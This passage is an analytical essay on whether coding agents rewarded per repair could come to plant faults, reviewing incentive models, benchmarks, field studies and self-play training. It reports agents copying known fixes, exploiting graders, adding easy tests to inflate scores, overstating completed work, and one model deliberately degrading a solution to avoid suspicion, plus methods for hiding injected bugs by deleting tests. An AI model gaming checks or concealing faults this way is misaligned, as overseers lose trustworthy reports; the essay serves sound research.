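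In the model, pay per fix leads to hurried repairs and neglected prevention. Accidental faults should then become more common, and each gives the employee another chance to earn a bonus. She can end up creating more work for herself, and earning more, without intending any harm. The model doesn't cover planted faults, because it has no task that damages the software. Including them would require a third task that costs the owner money and increases the number of repairs available. The employee would then choose that task whenever the bonus outweighed the effort and the risk of getting caught.

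### From contractors to software agents

The human cases show how people respond to the incentive when they have something to lose. Tinley went to prison for six months. A court can't imprison a model, but a customer can sue the company that sells it or cancel the contract. Those risks give the company a reason to prevent the model from planting faults, but they affect the model only if the company changes how it trains or supervises the model.

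Reputation restrains even people less than one might expect. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe a study in which a researcher named Schneider took a car with prepared defects to garages 91 times. On some visits he had moving boxes in the back of the car and said he was moving away. On others he said he lived nearby and wanted a regular mechanic. The prospect of repeat business lowered the average diagnosis fee from $59.75 to $37.70, but it did not change the repairs mechanics recommended or the prices they quoted. They recommended completely unnecessary repairs in about 30% of all visits. An agent that starts each task with no memory of the last has even less reason to protect its reputation, though its vendor still has a reputation to protect.

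Many people also pass up chances to cheat. When researchers posing as foreigners took taxis in Athens, drivers charged them the correct fare for the route 77% of the time, although they were unlikely to see these passengers again. In a laboratory study of 128 people acting as sellers, fewer than a quarter behaved as if they cared only about their own profit. Whether a software agent has similar scruples depends on its training, and scoring it per fix over a period that included both the breakage and the repair would reward it for losing them.

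Agents differ from people most in how little effort they need to create a problem. A rat farmer had to feed and house his animals, while a coding agent can change one line and later change it back in seconds. The effort that probably kept people from breeding cobras would hardly slow an agent down. Agents don't get tired, but they usually have a limited number of steps or budget, so they may still neglect testing when only repairs are rewarded. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of a fixed wage doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning. Salaried employees still do some work willingly, but a training algorithm learns nothing if every outcome earns the same reward.

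Agents also come in many copies. Tinley's bombs disrupted one client's work, but a habit that a model learned in training could appear within the same week at every company that uses it. Copies also make the habit easier to study. Nobody can rerun 2014 to see whether Tinley would have planted the bombs if Siemens had paid him a salary, but a researcher can run the same model a thousand times on the same code, with and without credit for repairs, and compare how often it breaks something.

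## How much later repair work do coding agents already create by accident?

To test whether credit for repairs changes how often a model breaks things, we need a baseline for how often it breaks things when it has nothing to gain. Three benchmarks from 2026 measure this under controlled conditions, and several studies from the same year follow agents' changes in real projects.

### Agents that build on their own work

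The SWE-Maintain benchmark by Pan and colleagues contains 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third tasks twice, once starting from code in which the developers had done the earlier tasks and once from their own attempts at them. The request, the model and the hidden tests stayed the same, so any consistent difference came from the inherited code. Each task began in a fresh session, so an agent could read its earlier code but did not remember writing it.

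Five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each ran with two models, producing 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code, and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. On the first task, where both runs in a pair started from identical code, the own-code runs did 1.8 points better, so chance is unlikely to explain the loss. The loss grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

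Maintainers also need earlier work to keep functioning. When Pan and colleagues also required every test from the earlier tasks to pass, agents succeeded 33.6% of the time starting from the developers' code and 19.6% starting from their own, a loss of 14.0 points. All of that loss came from the 68% of starting points that already failed an earlier test. Agents almost never repaired these failures, and only 1.9% of the tasks that began with one ended with every test passing. On these tasks, agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often than they did from the developers' code. When their own code passed all the earlier tests, agents did 2.3 points better from it than from the developers' code, a difference small enough to be chance.

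The agent that repeated its own line-splitting mistake was Claude Code, working on a library called unidiff. Its first task was to let the library read a list of code changes from a string. The developers wrapped the string in StringIO, a standard Python tool that makes a string behave like a file, which the library could already read. Claude Code instead split the string with a command that discarded the characters marking the end of each line. It never saw the hidden tests, so it had no sign that anything was wrong, and it used the same command in the library's main class on the next task. If users reported the mistake in both places, an agent scored per fix could earn two points for correcting one misunderstanding.

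The 68% overstates how much work the agents created, because a test from an earlier task also fails if the agent never did what that task asked. In 28% of the failing cases, the agent had produced no valid change on the preceding task, so it had left an old problem in place rather than adding a new one. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. In 26%, the code lacked a name or function signature that the tests expected, though some of this code may have worked but differed from the developers' design.

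It can even be unclear whether a change is a fault. One task asked an agent to make a schedule-reading library work under Python 3. The developers had defined some missing names once for the whole module, while the agent rewrote only the lines that the task exercised. Its version did what the request asked and passed the tests for that task and the next. But later code from the project's history relied on the developers' definitions, which the agent's version lacked, and 8 of the 10 tests for the third task failed.

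### Defects that surface months later

Other defects appear only after a project has tested, reviewed and released a change. A contributor to pytest, a Python testing tool, changed it to recognise virtual environments (isolated folders of installed packages) by looking for a standard marker file. Environments made with the package manager conda don't have that file, so pytest began to collect test files from inside installed packages. Users had reported the problem by day 23, and another contribution fixed it on day 25.

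*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 212 pairs of changes from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the first change introduced a defect and the second repaired it, with a median of 88 days between them. The paper's benchmark, Foresight-SWE, gives an agent only the original request, then runs the tests for both changes on its patch. Eleven models solved an average of 60.7% of the original tasks, but only 14.8% when they also had to avoid the later defect. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on this stricter measure, at 24.5%.

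When five of the eleven models were given a description of these defects and asked to repair them, they succeeded 91.2% of the time. The same five had solved the original task and avoided the defect in only 19.9% of cases. All eleven models failed one task where the defect needed only a one-line repair. The task was to change the order of two steps in a Python library, and the obvious solution read the output of a generator twice. A generator yields its values only once, so the second read returned nothing.

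Agents don't introduce defects this often in ordinary work. Patel and colleagues picked changes where the original author had made the mistake and the project had accepted it, so those authors would score zero on the same test. The benchmark is better evidence that agents miss what people miss than that agents are more careless than people.

Telling the agent to be careful helped, but it had a drawback. Patel and colleagues tried a prompt that told the agent to look for edge cases the request did not mention. They also tried the review commands built into Claude Code and Codex, which make the agent inspect its finished patch and repair any problems it finds. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of tasks solved, and the second is the percentage solved while avoiding the later defect.

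| Model | No extra step | Edge-case prompt | Self-review | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84 / 18 | 83 / 32 | 70 / 24 | 70 / 33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78 / 25 | 75 / 33 | 68 / 36 | 65 / 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60 / 17 | 45 / 14 | 57 / 18 | 42 / 14 |

With self-review, all three models avoided more defects but solved fewer tasks. The edge-case prompt helped the two stronger models but made Claude Sonnet 5 worse at both. In a task from the networking library aiohttp, Claude Opus 5 avoided the later defect with the edge-case prompt, but it also made cleanup changes that broke the tests for the original request.

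### Regressions over many rounds

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through much longer stretches of maintenance. In each of its 100 tasks, agents start from an old version of a Python project and work towards a later one, on average 233 days and 71 saved changes newer. They work in up to 20 rounds. In each round, an "architect" agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent edits the code to meet them. If the programmer accidentally breaks a test that used to pass, the architect finds it among the failures in the next round and can ask the programmer to repair it.

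The score depends on n(c), the number of tests that a version c of the code passes. If c passes at least as many tests as the starting version c₀, its value is the share of the distance to the target version c* that it has covered:

a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / (n(c*) − n(c₀))

If it passes fewer, the loss is divided by n(c₀), so breaking every test gives −1. Suppose the old version passes 60 tests and the target passes 100. Code that passes 80 then has a value of 0.5, and code that passes 45 has a value of −0.25. The final figure, called EvoScore, is a weighted average over the N rounds:

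e = (γa(c₁) + γ²a(c₂) + … + γᴺa(c_N)) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

In EvoScore, γ is at least 1, so later rounds count at least as much as earlier ones, whereas a discount factor makes later rewards count for less. Because the average includes the state of the code after every round, breaking a test and repairing it in a later round lowers the score. Like Russell and Norvig's reward for a clean floor, EvoScore gives no separate credit for the repair.

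Chen and colleagues tested 20 models and measured the share of tasks that each one finished without ever breaking a passing test. The share was below a quarter for most models and above half for only two, both Claude Opus models. In 12 of the 20, regressions (changes that make passing tests fail) became more frequent in later rounds. In 11, each regression tended to affect a smaller part of the test suite over time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models solve the easy requirements early and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones.

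These figures are probably worse than what happens in current practice, for two reasons. Both agents were instructed not to run any tests, which is the obvious way to notice a regression. The results also date from March 2026, and each company's newer models always had higher EvoScores than its older ones.

### What happens to agents' changes in real projects

Researchers follow pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project can accept, or merge, to learn how often these faults reach users and who repairs them. Benchmarks can't show either. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) studied 6,774 merged pull requests by five agents in popular open-source projects from December 2024 to July 2025. They searched for fixes to the same files within the next 30 days. Human reviewers and a language model then judged whether each fix corrected the agent's earlier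 change.

Of the 4,505 agent changes with a full 30 days of follow-up, 4.5% led to a confirmed fix. In a comparison over the same period, the rate was 3.7% for agents' changes and 2.3% for people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week, so a score covering even one week would often include both the fault and its repair.

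The same agent submitted 69.6% of the confirmed fixes to agents' changes. Together, these figures imply that about 3 in every 100 merged agent changes led to a repair by the same agent, which is probably the most direct measurement of self-created work so far. "The same agent" means the same product, such as Copilot or Devin, not necessarily the same model version or session. Self-repair is not unique to agents, since Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite earlier studies in which individual developers fixed roughly half of their own defects.

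*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked every line that people and agents added to 182 projects over about a year, up to May 2026. Overall, later commits changed or removed agents' lines about as often as people's, but corrective changes affected agents' lines at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Agents had made close to half of those fixes to agents' lines. Agents' code needed more maintenance relative to people's in projects that merged more changes without review.

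Reverts, which undo a change completely, vary more by product. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed merged changes for 90 days and found revert rates of 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% for Devin and 11.5% for people. The other three agents did not differ clearly from people. Kraishan searched for revert messages on the file each change had altered most, so some of these reverts may have undone somebody else's work on that file. Xia and Miller found no significant difference in reverts between agents and people.

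Two other studies suggest that agents cause fewer bugs than people do. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the changes that had introduced the bugs and found that agents' pull requests were slightly less often responsible than people's. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked at fixes made by humans and identified who had made the previous change to the same file. Claude Code had made that change only a third as often as its share of all commits would predict. But this method leaves out fixes made by agents, so it would miss most of the faults agents introduce if agents repair most of their own, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found.

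Some of the disagreement comes from the methods. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) repeated the designs of five earlier studies on a single collection of 854,139 lines, and changing one design choice was enough to change each result. One such choice is how to identify bug fixes. Language models matched human judgement much better than keyword rules did, and Xia and Miller's result on corrective changes depended on which of the two methods Rahman and colleagues used. Both studies that favour agents rely on keywords.

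Rahman and colleagues also found that people make most of the later changes to agents' code, whichever way they counted the changes. When an agent makes such a change, it is almost always the agent that wrote the code. This is compatible with the 69.6% figure, because most later changes extend or reorganise code and only some correct a recent mistake. The field studies suggest that agents' changes need somewhat more repair than people's. The difference varies widely between products, and the estimate depends heavily on the method.

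### How a score could favour carelessness

Scoring can lead software to behave badly even when the software does no planning. Before language models, many automated repair tools generated candidate patches and kept those that passed the tests. Pan and colleagues cite two 2015 papers, one by Qi and colleagues and one by Smith and colleagues, which showed that these patches could still be wrong. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem, known as test-suite overfitting, as plausible but incorrect patches that only get around the failing tests. The tools, which did not account for future credit, kept bad patches because their selection rule could not distinguish them from good ones.

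A per-fix score could favour careless agents in a similar way, because it can reward the same careless work twice: once for completing the task, and again for repairing the fault left behind. Let s be the share of tasks that an agent solves, f the share of those solutions that leave a fault which later comes back to it, and r the share of those faults that it repairs. Its average score per task is

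s + sfr

A careful agent that solves the same number of tasks but leaves no faults scores only s. If the owner deducts a point for each new fault, the careless agent's score becomes s − sf(1 − r), which is never more than s.

Results from Foresight-SWE show roughly how large the second reward could be. The five models that also attempted the later repairs solved about 75 of every 100 original tasks but left the later defect in place in about 55 of those 75. If every defect came back to them and they repaired 91% of them, they would score about 125 points, compared with 75 for an agent that solved the same tasks cleanly. But every task in that benchmark contains a known trap. At the rate Takerngsaksiri and colleagues measured, repairs by the same agent would add only about 3 points per 100 merged changes. That is probably an underestimate, since their method misses fixes that took more than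 30 days or involved different files, but it suggests that the second reward is still small in ordinary work.

The lower score for careful work may matter more. In the table above, every extra step reduced the share of tasks solved. A developer who chose prompts by that number alone would remove all of these steps, including the edge-case prompt for GPT-5.6 Sol, which lowers the share of tasks solved by about 2 points but avoids the later defect in 13 more tasks out of every 100. A vendor that wants its product to close as many tickets as possible has the same reason to skip the review. This incentive to be careless exists even if another agent, or nobody, repairs the faults.

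It is still an inference that training or selection makes agents more careless in this way. None of these studies trained an agent with rewards for later repairs, and the usual all-or-nothing reward for separate tasks doesn't include them. Patel and colleagues note that some recent work trains agents on sequences of dependent changes. That training could reward later repairs if each repair earned its own points. An agent trained that way might leave faults without planning to repair them, because attempts that left faults had scored higher. The faults would look accidental even though the reward had made them more common.

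An experiment could test this by training two copies of a model on the same long sequences of tasks, with a point for every repair. One copy would repair its own faults, while a different agent would repair the other's. Both copies would then attempt new tasks with no points for later repairs. If the copy that had repaired its own faults left more of them than the other copy, the points for repairing them would be the likely cause. If both copies left about the same number of faults, and more than the original model did, the extra effort that careful work takes would be a better explanation.

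## Do coding agents exploit scores, and has one been caught planting faults?

Coding agents are often willing to exploit their scores, which is a precondition for planting faults. The clearest measurements are of copying, where an agent passes the tests by finding the repair a developer wrote years earlier.

### Copying the known fix

Benchmarks in the SWE-bench family use real bugs from public projects, so the fix is usually on the web, and sometimes also in the version history that comes with the agent's copy of the code. Cursor, which sells a coding agent and trains its own model, Composer, measured how often agents look up these fixes (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). A second agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. It saw the bug report and every step, but not whether the attempt had passed. In 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had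 retrieved the known fix instead of working one out. Most often it found the developers' change on the web and reproduced it almost word for word.

Cursor then removed the version history and blocked the network, except for a list of sites that supply software packages. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. If 63% of Opus's successes were copies, copying supplied about 55 of its 87 points, yet it lost only 14 points when it could no longer copy. It could apparently have solved roughly three quarters of the tasks it copied without copying.

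Copying a published fix counts as reward hacking here because the score is supposed to measure whether the agent can fix a bug on its own. Copying isn't bad conduct in itself, since an engineer who found a published fix would be right to use it.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether agents look for the answer even when it isn't available. The sandbox had no network connection and no project history later than the bug, and the agents could read files but not change them. The 20 tasks came from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, and each model attempted each task three times. Nearly every model searched for the fix, first in the project's history and then, in some cases, across the whole disk. Gui's most serious category includes listing the installed libraries, which is also a normal way to investigate a failed build, so some of these searches may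 have been ordinary debugging. Searching the version-control system's internal storage for deleted changes is harder to explain as debugging.

Gui's models mostly looked for a shortcut after an honest attempt had stalled, whereas Opus copied fixes for tasks it could have solved. The difference may be due to how much effort the shortcut takes. Finding the fix can take a single command on the open web, but in a sealed sandbox it takes a long search that will probably fail.

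### Shortcuts in longer jobs

Agents also take shortcuts when nobody has published the answer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step jobs such as searching logs and speeding up programs. One job was to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found a grader file that listed the answers and copied them in two steps. Another job was to train a model and report how well it performed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checks submissions, saw that it never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with made-up results.

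Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They jumped when a chain of tasks reached its fifth step, the first that the grader checks against criteria the agent can't see. They also rose for all 13 models on harder versions of the tasks, although the available shortcuts stayed the same. Honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. Thaman concludes that models turn to an exploit when it is simpler than honest work. Whether an agent in the web shop gains by planting faults depends on much the same comparison.

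*BAITBENCH* (2026) reports a much higher rate. In machine-learning tasks that contained known shortcuts, 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents counted as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents frequently submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid. But the tasks used artificial data and only three kinds of shortcut, all added deliberately to tempt the agents. The 57.1% therefore measures how often agents take an easy shortcut when one is present, and doesn't show how often they encounter one in real work.

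Severe misconduct seems to be much rarer in ordinary use. Researchers had language models review 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection and some from their own work, for two kinds of misbehaviour. In 1.9% of the public sessions, there was a severe case of an agent weakening tests or review without permission, and in 1.8% there was a severe case of an agent overstating what it had finished or checked. Some agents merged changes without authorisation or claimed approvals they had never received. This behaviour is closer to concealing faults than to planting them, and the models did not look for planted faults.

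### Shortcuts learned in training

Developers have seen agents learn to copy existing fixes during training. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes reinforcement learning on real software tasks. The team first removed the usual ways to reach the fix, including each project's links to its online repository. Late in training, the agents found new ones, such as reconnecting their copy of the code to GitHub or downloading the project again.

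The team blocked any command that combined a repository link with a network tool, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. It kept network access because agents need it to install packages and read documentation. Agents trained without this blocker learned to retrieve the answers as they became more capable. When the blocker was used, the team found by manual inspection that copying had practically disappeared, and the average attempt grew from 50 to 130 turns as the agents learned to carry out longer repairs.

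The report describes no instruction to look for the answers. The training algorithm reinforced attempts that completed the task, including those that copied the answers. Planting faults offered no similar way to earn reward, because the Qwen team rewarded each finished task separately. Closing known leaks may not be enough to prevent cheating. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which covers the training of another model, Qwen-Turbo, describes a monitor that logs each attempt's commands, network use and edits, because agents may discover unanticipated shortcuts as they improve.

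Thaman's results also suggest that training is a cause. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on worked examples and R1-Zero mainly with reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the tasks 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. Everything DeepSeek did after the base model differed between the two, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning alone caused the gap.

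### Do stronger models cheat more?

Cursor's figures suggest that newer Claude models rely more on copying. The table gives each model's score on SWE-bench Multilingual at the highest effort setting Cursor listed, first under ordinary conditions and then without access to the history or most of the network.

| Model | Ordinary score (%) | Sealed score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3 | 76.1 | 0.3 |
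| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8 | 80.5 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2 | 82.0 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0 | 75.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8 | 74.4 | 3.4 |

Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the ordinary score rose by almost 15 points but the sealed score rose by only 6. More than half of the apparent improvement therefore depended on access to the web or the project's history. OpenAI's models do not follow this pattern, since the gap between the two scores was slightly smaller for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4.

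Thaman's results are also mixed. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate of the 13 models, at 88.5%, and never exploited a standard task. OpenAI's o3 was nearly as successful, at 87.9%, and had an exploit rate of 11.8%. Yet among OpenAI's models, the exploit rate rose from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3 as reinforcement learning became a larger part of training.

A stronger model is better able to find and use a shortcut, but whether it does probably depends more on what the developer rewarded in training and how hard the task is to do honestly. Instructions also matter. Jain notes that attempts to cheat increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping, and a customer could easily give a maintenance agent the same instruction.

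### What would count as a planted fault?

The agents in these studies exploited scores, but the test for planting a fault is stricter. The agent must have caused the fault, received credit for repairing it, and caused it because of that credit.

Version history can often establish the first part, and scoring records can often establish the second. The third requires finding out whether the agent would still have caused the fault if the repair had earned it nothing. An agent's written reasoning helps but isn't reliable. Thaman found that models that reveal their reasoning gave no explicit rationale for 28% of exploits. The rationales for the other 72% usually presented the exploit as a sensible way to save time.

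Most of the evidence so far meets only part of this test. Agents in open-source projects repair some of their own faults, but nothing suggests that they left those faults in order to repair them. Even David Tinley's guilty plea did not establish his motive.

### The nearest cases

In *My AI Hacked Its Reward System*, James Miles describes asking Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, to write a C compiler. He told it to calculate its "reward signal" as the fraction of tests that passed. He had meant to forbid changes to the tests, but output from Google's Gemini model convinced him that some of them would turn out to be wrong. When Claude reached seven hard tests that it could not pass quickly, it skipped them and added easier ones until 341 of 348 tests (98.0%) passed.

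Scoring by ratio made this attractive. Fixing one of the hard bugs, each of which Claude had compared to a day's debugging, would have raised the score to 342 out of 348, or 98.3%. Adding 58 tests that already passed would have raised it to exactly the same percentage, with 399 out of 406.

Claude wrote the compiler, so it was loosely responsible for the seven failures. But it gained credit by adding tests and left the failures alone until Miles objected, so it was inventing work rather than planting faults. The evidence of motive is also weak. When Miles asked why it was adding tests, Claude said it wanted to cover more of the language. It admitted to gaming the reward only after he told it to look at the numbers and the list of skipped tests. Claude had already agreed with several of his criticisms earlier in the project, so its admission may show little more than a readiness to agree.

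In another case, a program earned rewards for repeated actions because of a bookkeeping mistake. *The Fly That Stopped* (Moutesidis, 2026) studied a scheduler, not a language model, that looks for security holes in websites by choosing which scanning tool to run next. Its score included a reward for novelty. Some tools recorded an empty web address, so the system failed to recognise repeats and rewarded the scheduler for novelty each time it ran them again. One version of the scheduler kept running a tool that always failed, and scored +44.4. Another version did the same with a tool that recorded its address correctly, and scored −8.1.

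The scheduler neither created the recording error nor repaired anything. It isn't clear that the rewards caused the repetition, since the version that lost points did the same thing. The case is still a warning for anyone who rewards repairs. If a ticket system opened a new ticket each time an agent restarted a service, the agent could collect credit for work that its own tools generated.

Some game-playing agents have kept their supply of rewarded work going on purpose, or at least because training rewarded it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many from the researchers involved. In one, researchers trained teams of agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II and rewarded them for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some units' shields grow back, and the agents learned to spare these units, wait for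 the shields to recover and damage them again. Like the web-shop agent that restarts a leaking program, they scored more by not finishing the job. The reward convincingly explains their behaviour, but the game restored the shields, and the agents were rewarded for damage rather than repair.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's published report on Claude Mythos in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately degraded solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." The model introduced errors with an evaluator in mind, which is closer to the motive for planting faults than anything in the compiler project. But it did so to avoid suspicion, and nothing in the account suggests that it expected credit for correcting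 the errors later.

None of these cases passes the test. Eighteen of the accounts collected by Dharna and colleagues concern gamed scores, broken constraints or language models, and none describes a planted fault. That is limited reassurance, because the catalogue is a selection and mostly leaves out staged safety tests. AI companies' incident reports or recent news may contain a closer case. Planted faults would also be easy to miss. Cursor's auditor looked for copied fixes, and the reviewers of the 8,600 sessions looked for overstated success and weakened oversight. Neither search would have caught an agent that broke a working function and later repaired it.

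### Would an agent plan that far ahead?

One reason to doubt that agents will plant faults is that the cheating seen so far is mostly aimed at immediate gains. Opus copied a fix to finish the bug it was working on, and Claude added tests to raise its current ratio. Planting a fault for a later task takes effort now, risks failing a test, and benefits the agent only if the same agent is later given that fault to fix. Ordinary training gives a model no practice at this, because it scores each task separately. Gui argues that models learned to search for answers from training tasks that leaked them, and that this is a shortcut, not a sign of intelligence. If agents mostly repeat what has worked before, they have had little chance to learn that planting faults works.

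The opposing argument is that training can teach a more general strategy of finding out what the grader rewards and then doing it. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. They tested for it in versions of a model saved at different points in the training of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. They wanted to change what the model believed about its grader, but it might suspect a test if the prompt stated this directly, so they trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse.

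Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. With the version from early in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. With the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. Because the two copies differed only in their invented documents, their beliefs about the grader and the leadership must have caused the gap. Separate tests with harmless choices of coding style suggested that beliefs about the grader mattered most, because the model increasingly sided with the grader during training while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

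*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, gives an example in which a user asked the late version of the model for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt implied that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4.

More varied training may encourage reward-seeking. A trick such as searching a project's history earns reward only on tasks where the history contains the answer, while working out what the grader scores highly can earn reward on almost any task. In the simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can prevail even if it is rare at the start, provided the training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use such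 measurements to check whether repair credit, in particular, was making planted faults more common.

The evidence for reward-seeking has important limits. The o3 versions had not gone through safety training, so they may have behaved worse than public models. The blogger vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One possible reason is that Olmo 3 received less reinforcement learning than o3. Still, the failed replication is a reason not to assume that every model becomes a reward-seeker. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that misbehaviour increasingly resembles a general drive to do well in training and evaluations, though it describes this misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent.

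Reward-seeking also doesn't imply long-term planning. A model may seek a high grade on its current task and be indifferent to its grade on the next. It would then have no reason to plant a fault for a later task, but it might plant one within a long run that rewarded each repair separately. Højmark and colleagues describe models that could have an interest in later scores, because they would seek a grader's approval to protect another goal, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence. Current models could pay attention to graders without having such goals.

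### What each view predicts

If agents cheat mainly through learned habits, planted faults should appear first in models trained on tasks where a single score covered both causing a fault and repairing it. A model without that training should not start planting faults just because a customer pays per fix, and telling it about the payment should make little difference. A model that had learned the habit might keep planting faults after the payments stopped, until further training removed the habit.

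A reward-seeking model could start planting faults as soon as it learned that repairs earned credit, even if it had never been trained on such a score. It should stop if it believed an audit would cancel the credit, and start again if it thought the audit had ended. It might also plant nothing when tested for this behaviour, because it would recognise what the test rewarded. Højmark and colleagues saw something similar when GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and sided with the user.

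Their method could be adapted to tell these explanations apart. One copy of a model would learn from invented documents that graders reward each repair, and another that graders reward only software that keeps working. Both would then maintain the same code. If the first copy broke more working functions than the second, its belief about credit would be the likely cause, and that causal link is the third part of the test for a planted fault. Researchers could then move the repair into a separate, later task. A model that planted faults only when the repair came in the same run would be seeking reward, but only within a single run.

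For now, planting faults across separate tasks looks unlikely to be common, because it requires both reward-seeking and a concern for later scores, and only reward-seeking has direct experimental support. Planting faults within one long run is easier to imagine. The agent would only need to notice that each repair earns a point and that breaking something takes one more edit, and agents already notice less obvious loopholes.

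## What happens when a model is trained to plant bugs as well as fix them?

Some developers already train models to break working code on purpose. Training a coding agent takes thousands of bugs that come with tests, and real projects supply a limited number, so these developers have one model both create bugs and repair them. They call this self-play, after the programs that learned chess and Go by playing against themselves. These bugs don't count as planted faults because the model is assigned to create them, but it still practises the skill that planting requires. Its designers also have to reward both breaking and repairing without letting either reward undermine the other.

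Models can break code in repairable ways without special training. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) told agents to insert bugs into 222 working machine-learning projects. This produced 6,674 broken versions, each verified by running it. They controlled the difficulty by setting how much the agents had to change. The best of 14 models repaired 95% of projects with one bug each, but in the hardest tier, with around 50 bugs per project, the best model repaired only 9%.

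### How Self-Play SWE-RL works

Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, introduced Self-Play SWE-RL in December 2025 in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. One model plays two roles, depending on its prompt: an injector that breaks the code and a fixer that repairs it. The injector starts with a working copy of a project and no information about its tests. It works out how to run them and then hands over five files:

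- a script that runs the tests
- a list of the test files
- a program that turns the output into a list of passes and failures
- a patch that introduces the bug
- a patch that deletes or weakens tests so that they no longer catch the bug

For the matplotlib formatter, the bug patch might remove the code that keeps an offset of 1, and the other patch might delete the test that checks for that offset. The fixer would then receive the broken project, with the deleted test as its description of what the code should do.

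The injector therefore practises hiding bugs as well as planting them. Its instructions are to avoid comments that would give the bug away and to delete tests rather than comment them out, because commented-out tests would be an obvious hint.

Before the fixer starts, the system runs the tests to check the bug. Enough tests must pass on the original code, enough of them must fail once the bug is added, and some of those failures must disappear when the tests are weakened. The bug must change a minimum number of files. To catch files changed only to reach that minimum, the system restores each one on its own and rejects the bug unless each restored file makes at least one failing test pass. The system deletes the project's history so the fixer can't look up the original code, and it restores the original test files before grading so the fixer gains nothing by editing them.

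The fixer usually gets eight attempts at each bug. It earns 1 for an attempt that passes every test and −1 for any other, so if s is the share of attempts that succeed, its average reward is 2s − 1. The injector's reward depends on s too:

- −1 if the bug fails a check
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s if s is in between

| Successful attempts | Injector's reward | Fixer's average reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
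| 0 of 8 | −0.8 | −1 | −1.8 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.775 | −0.75 | 0.025 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 7 of 8 | −0.575 | 0.75 | 0.175 |
| 8 of 8 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

The injector earns the most from a bug that the fixer repairs once in eight attempts. But if it aims for bugs that hard, it risks all eight attempts failing. When each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the injector's expected reward is

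1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

which is highest when p is about 0.26. Wei and colleagues put the best target at around 0.2. Either way, the injector does best with bugs that the fixer can repair but usually doesn't.

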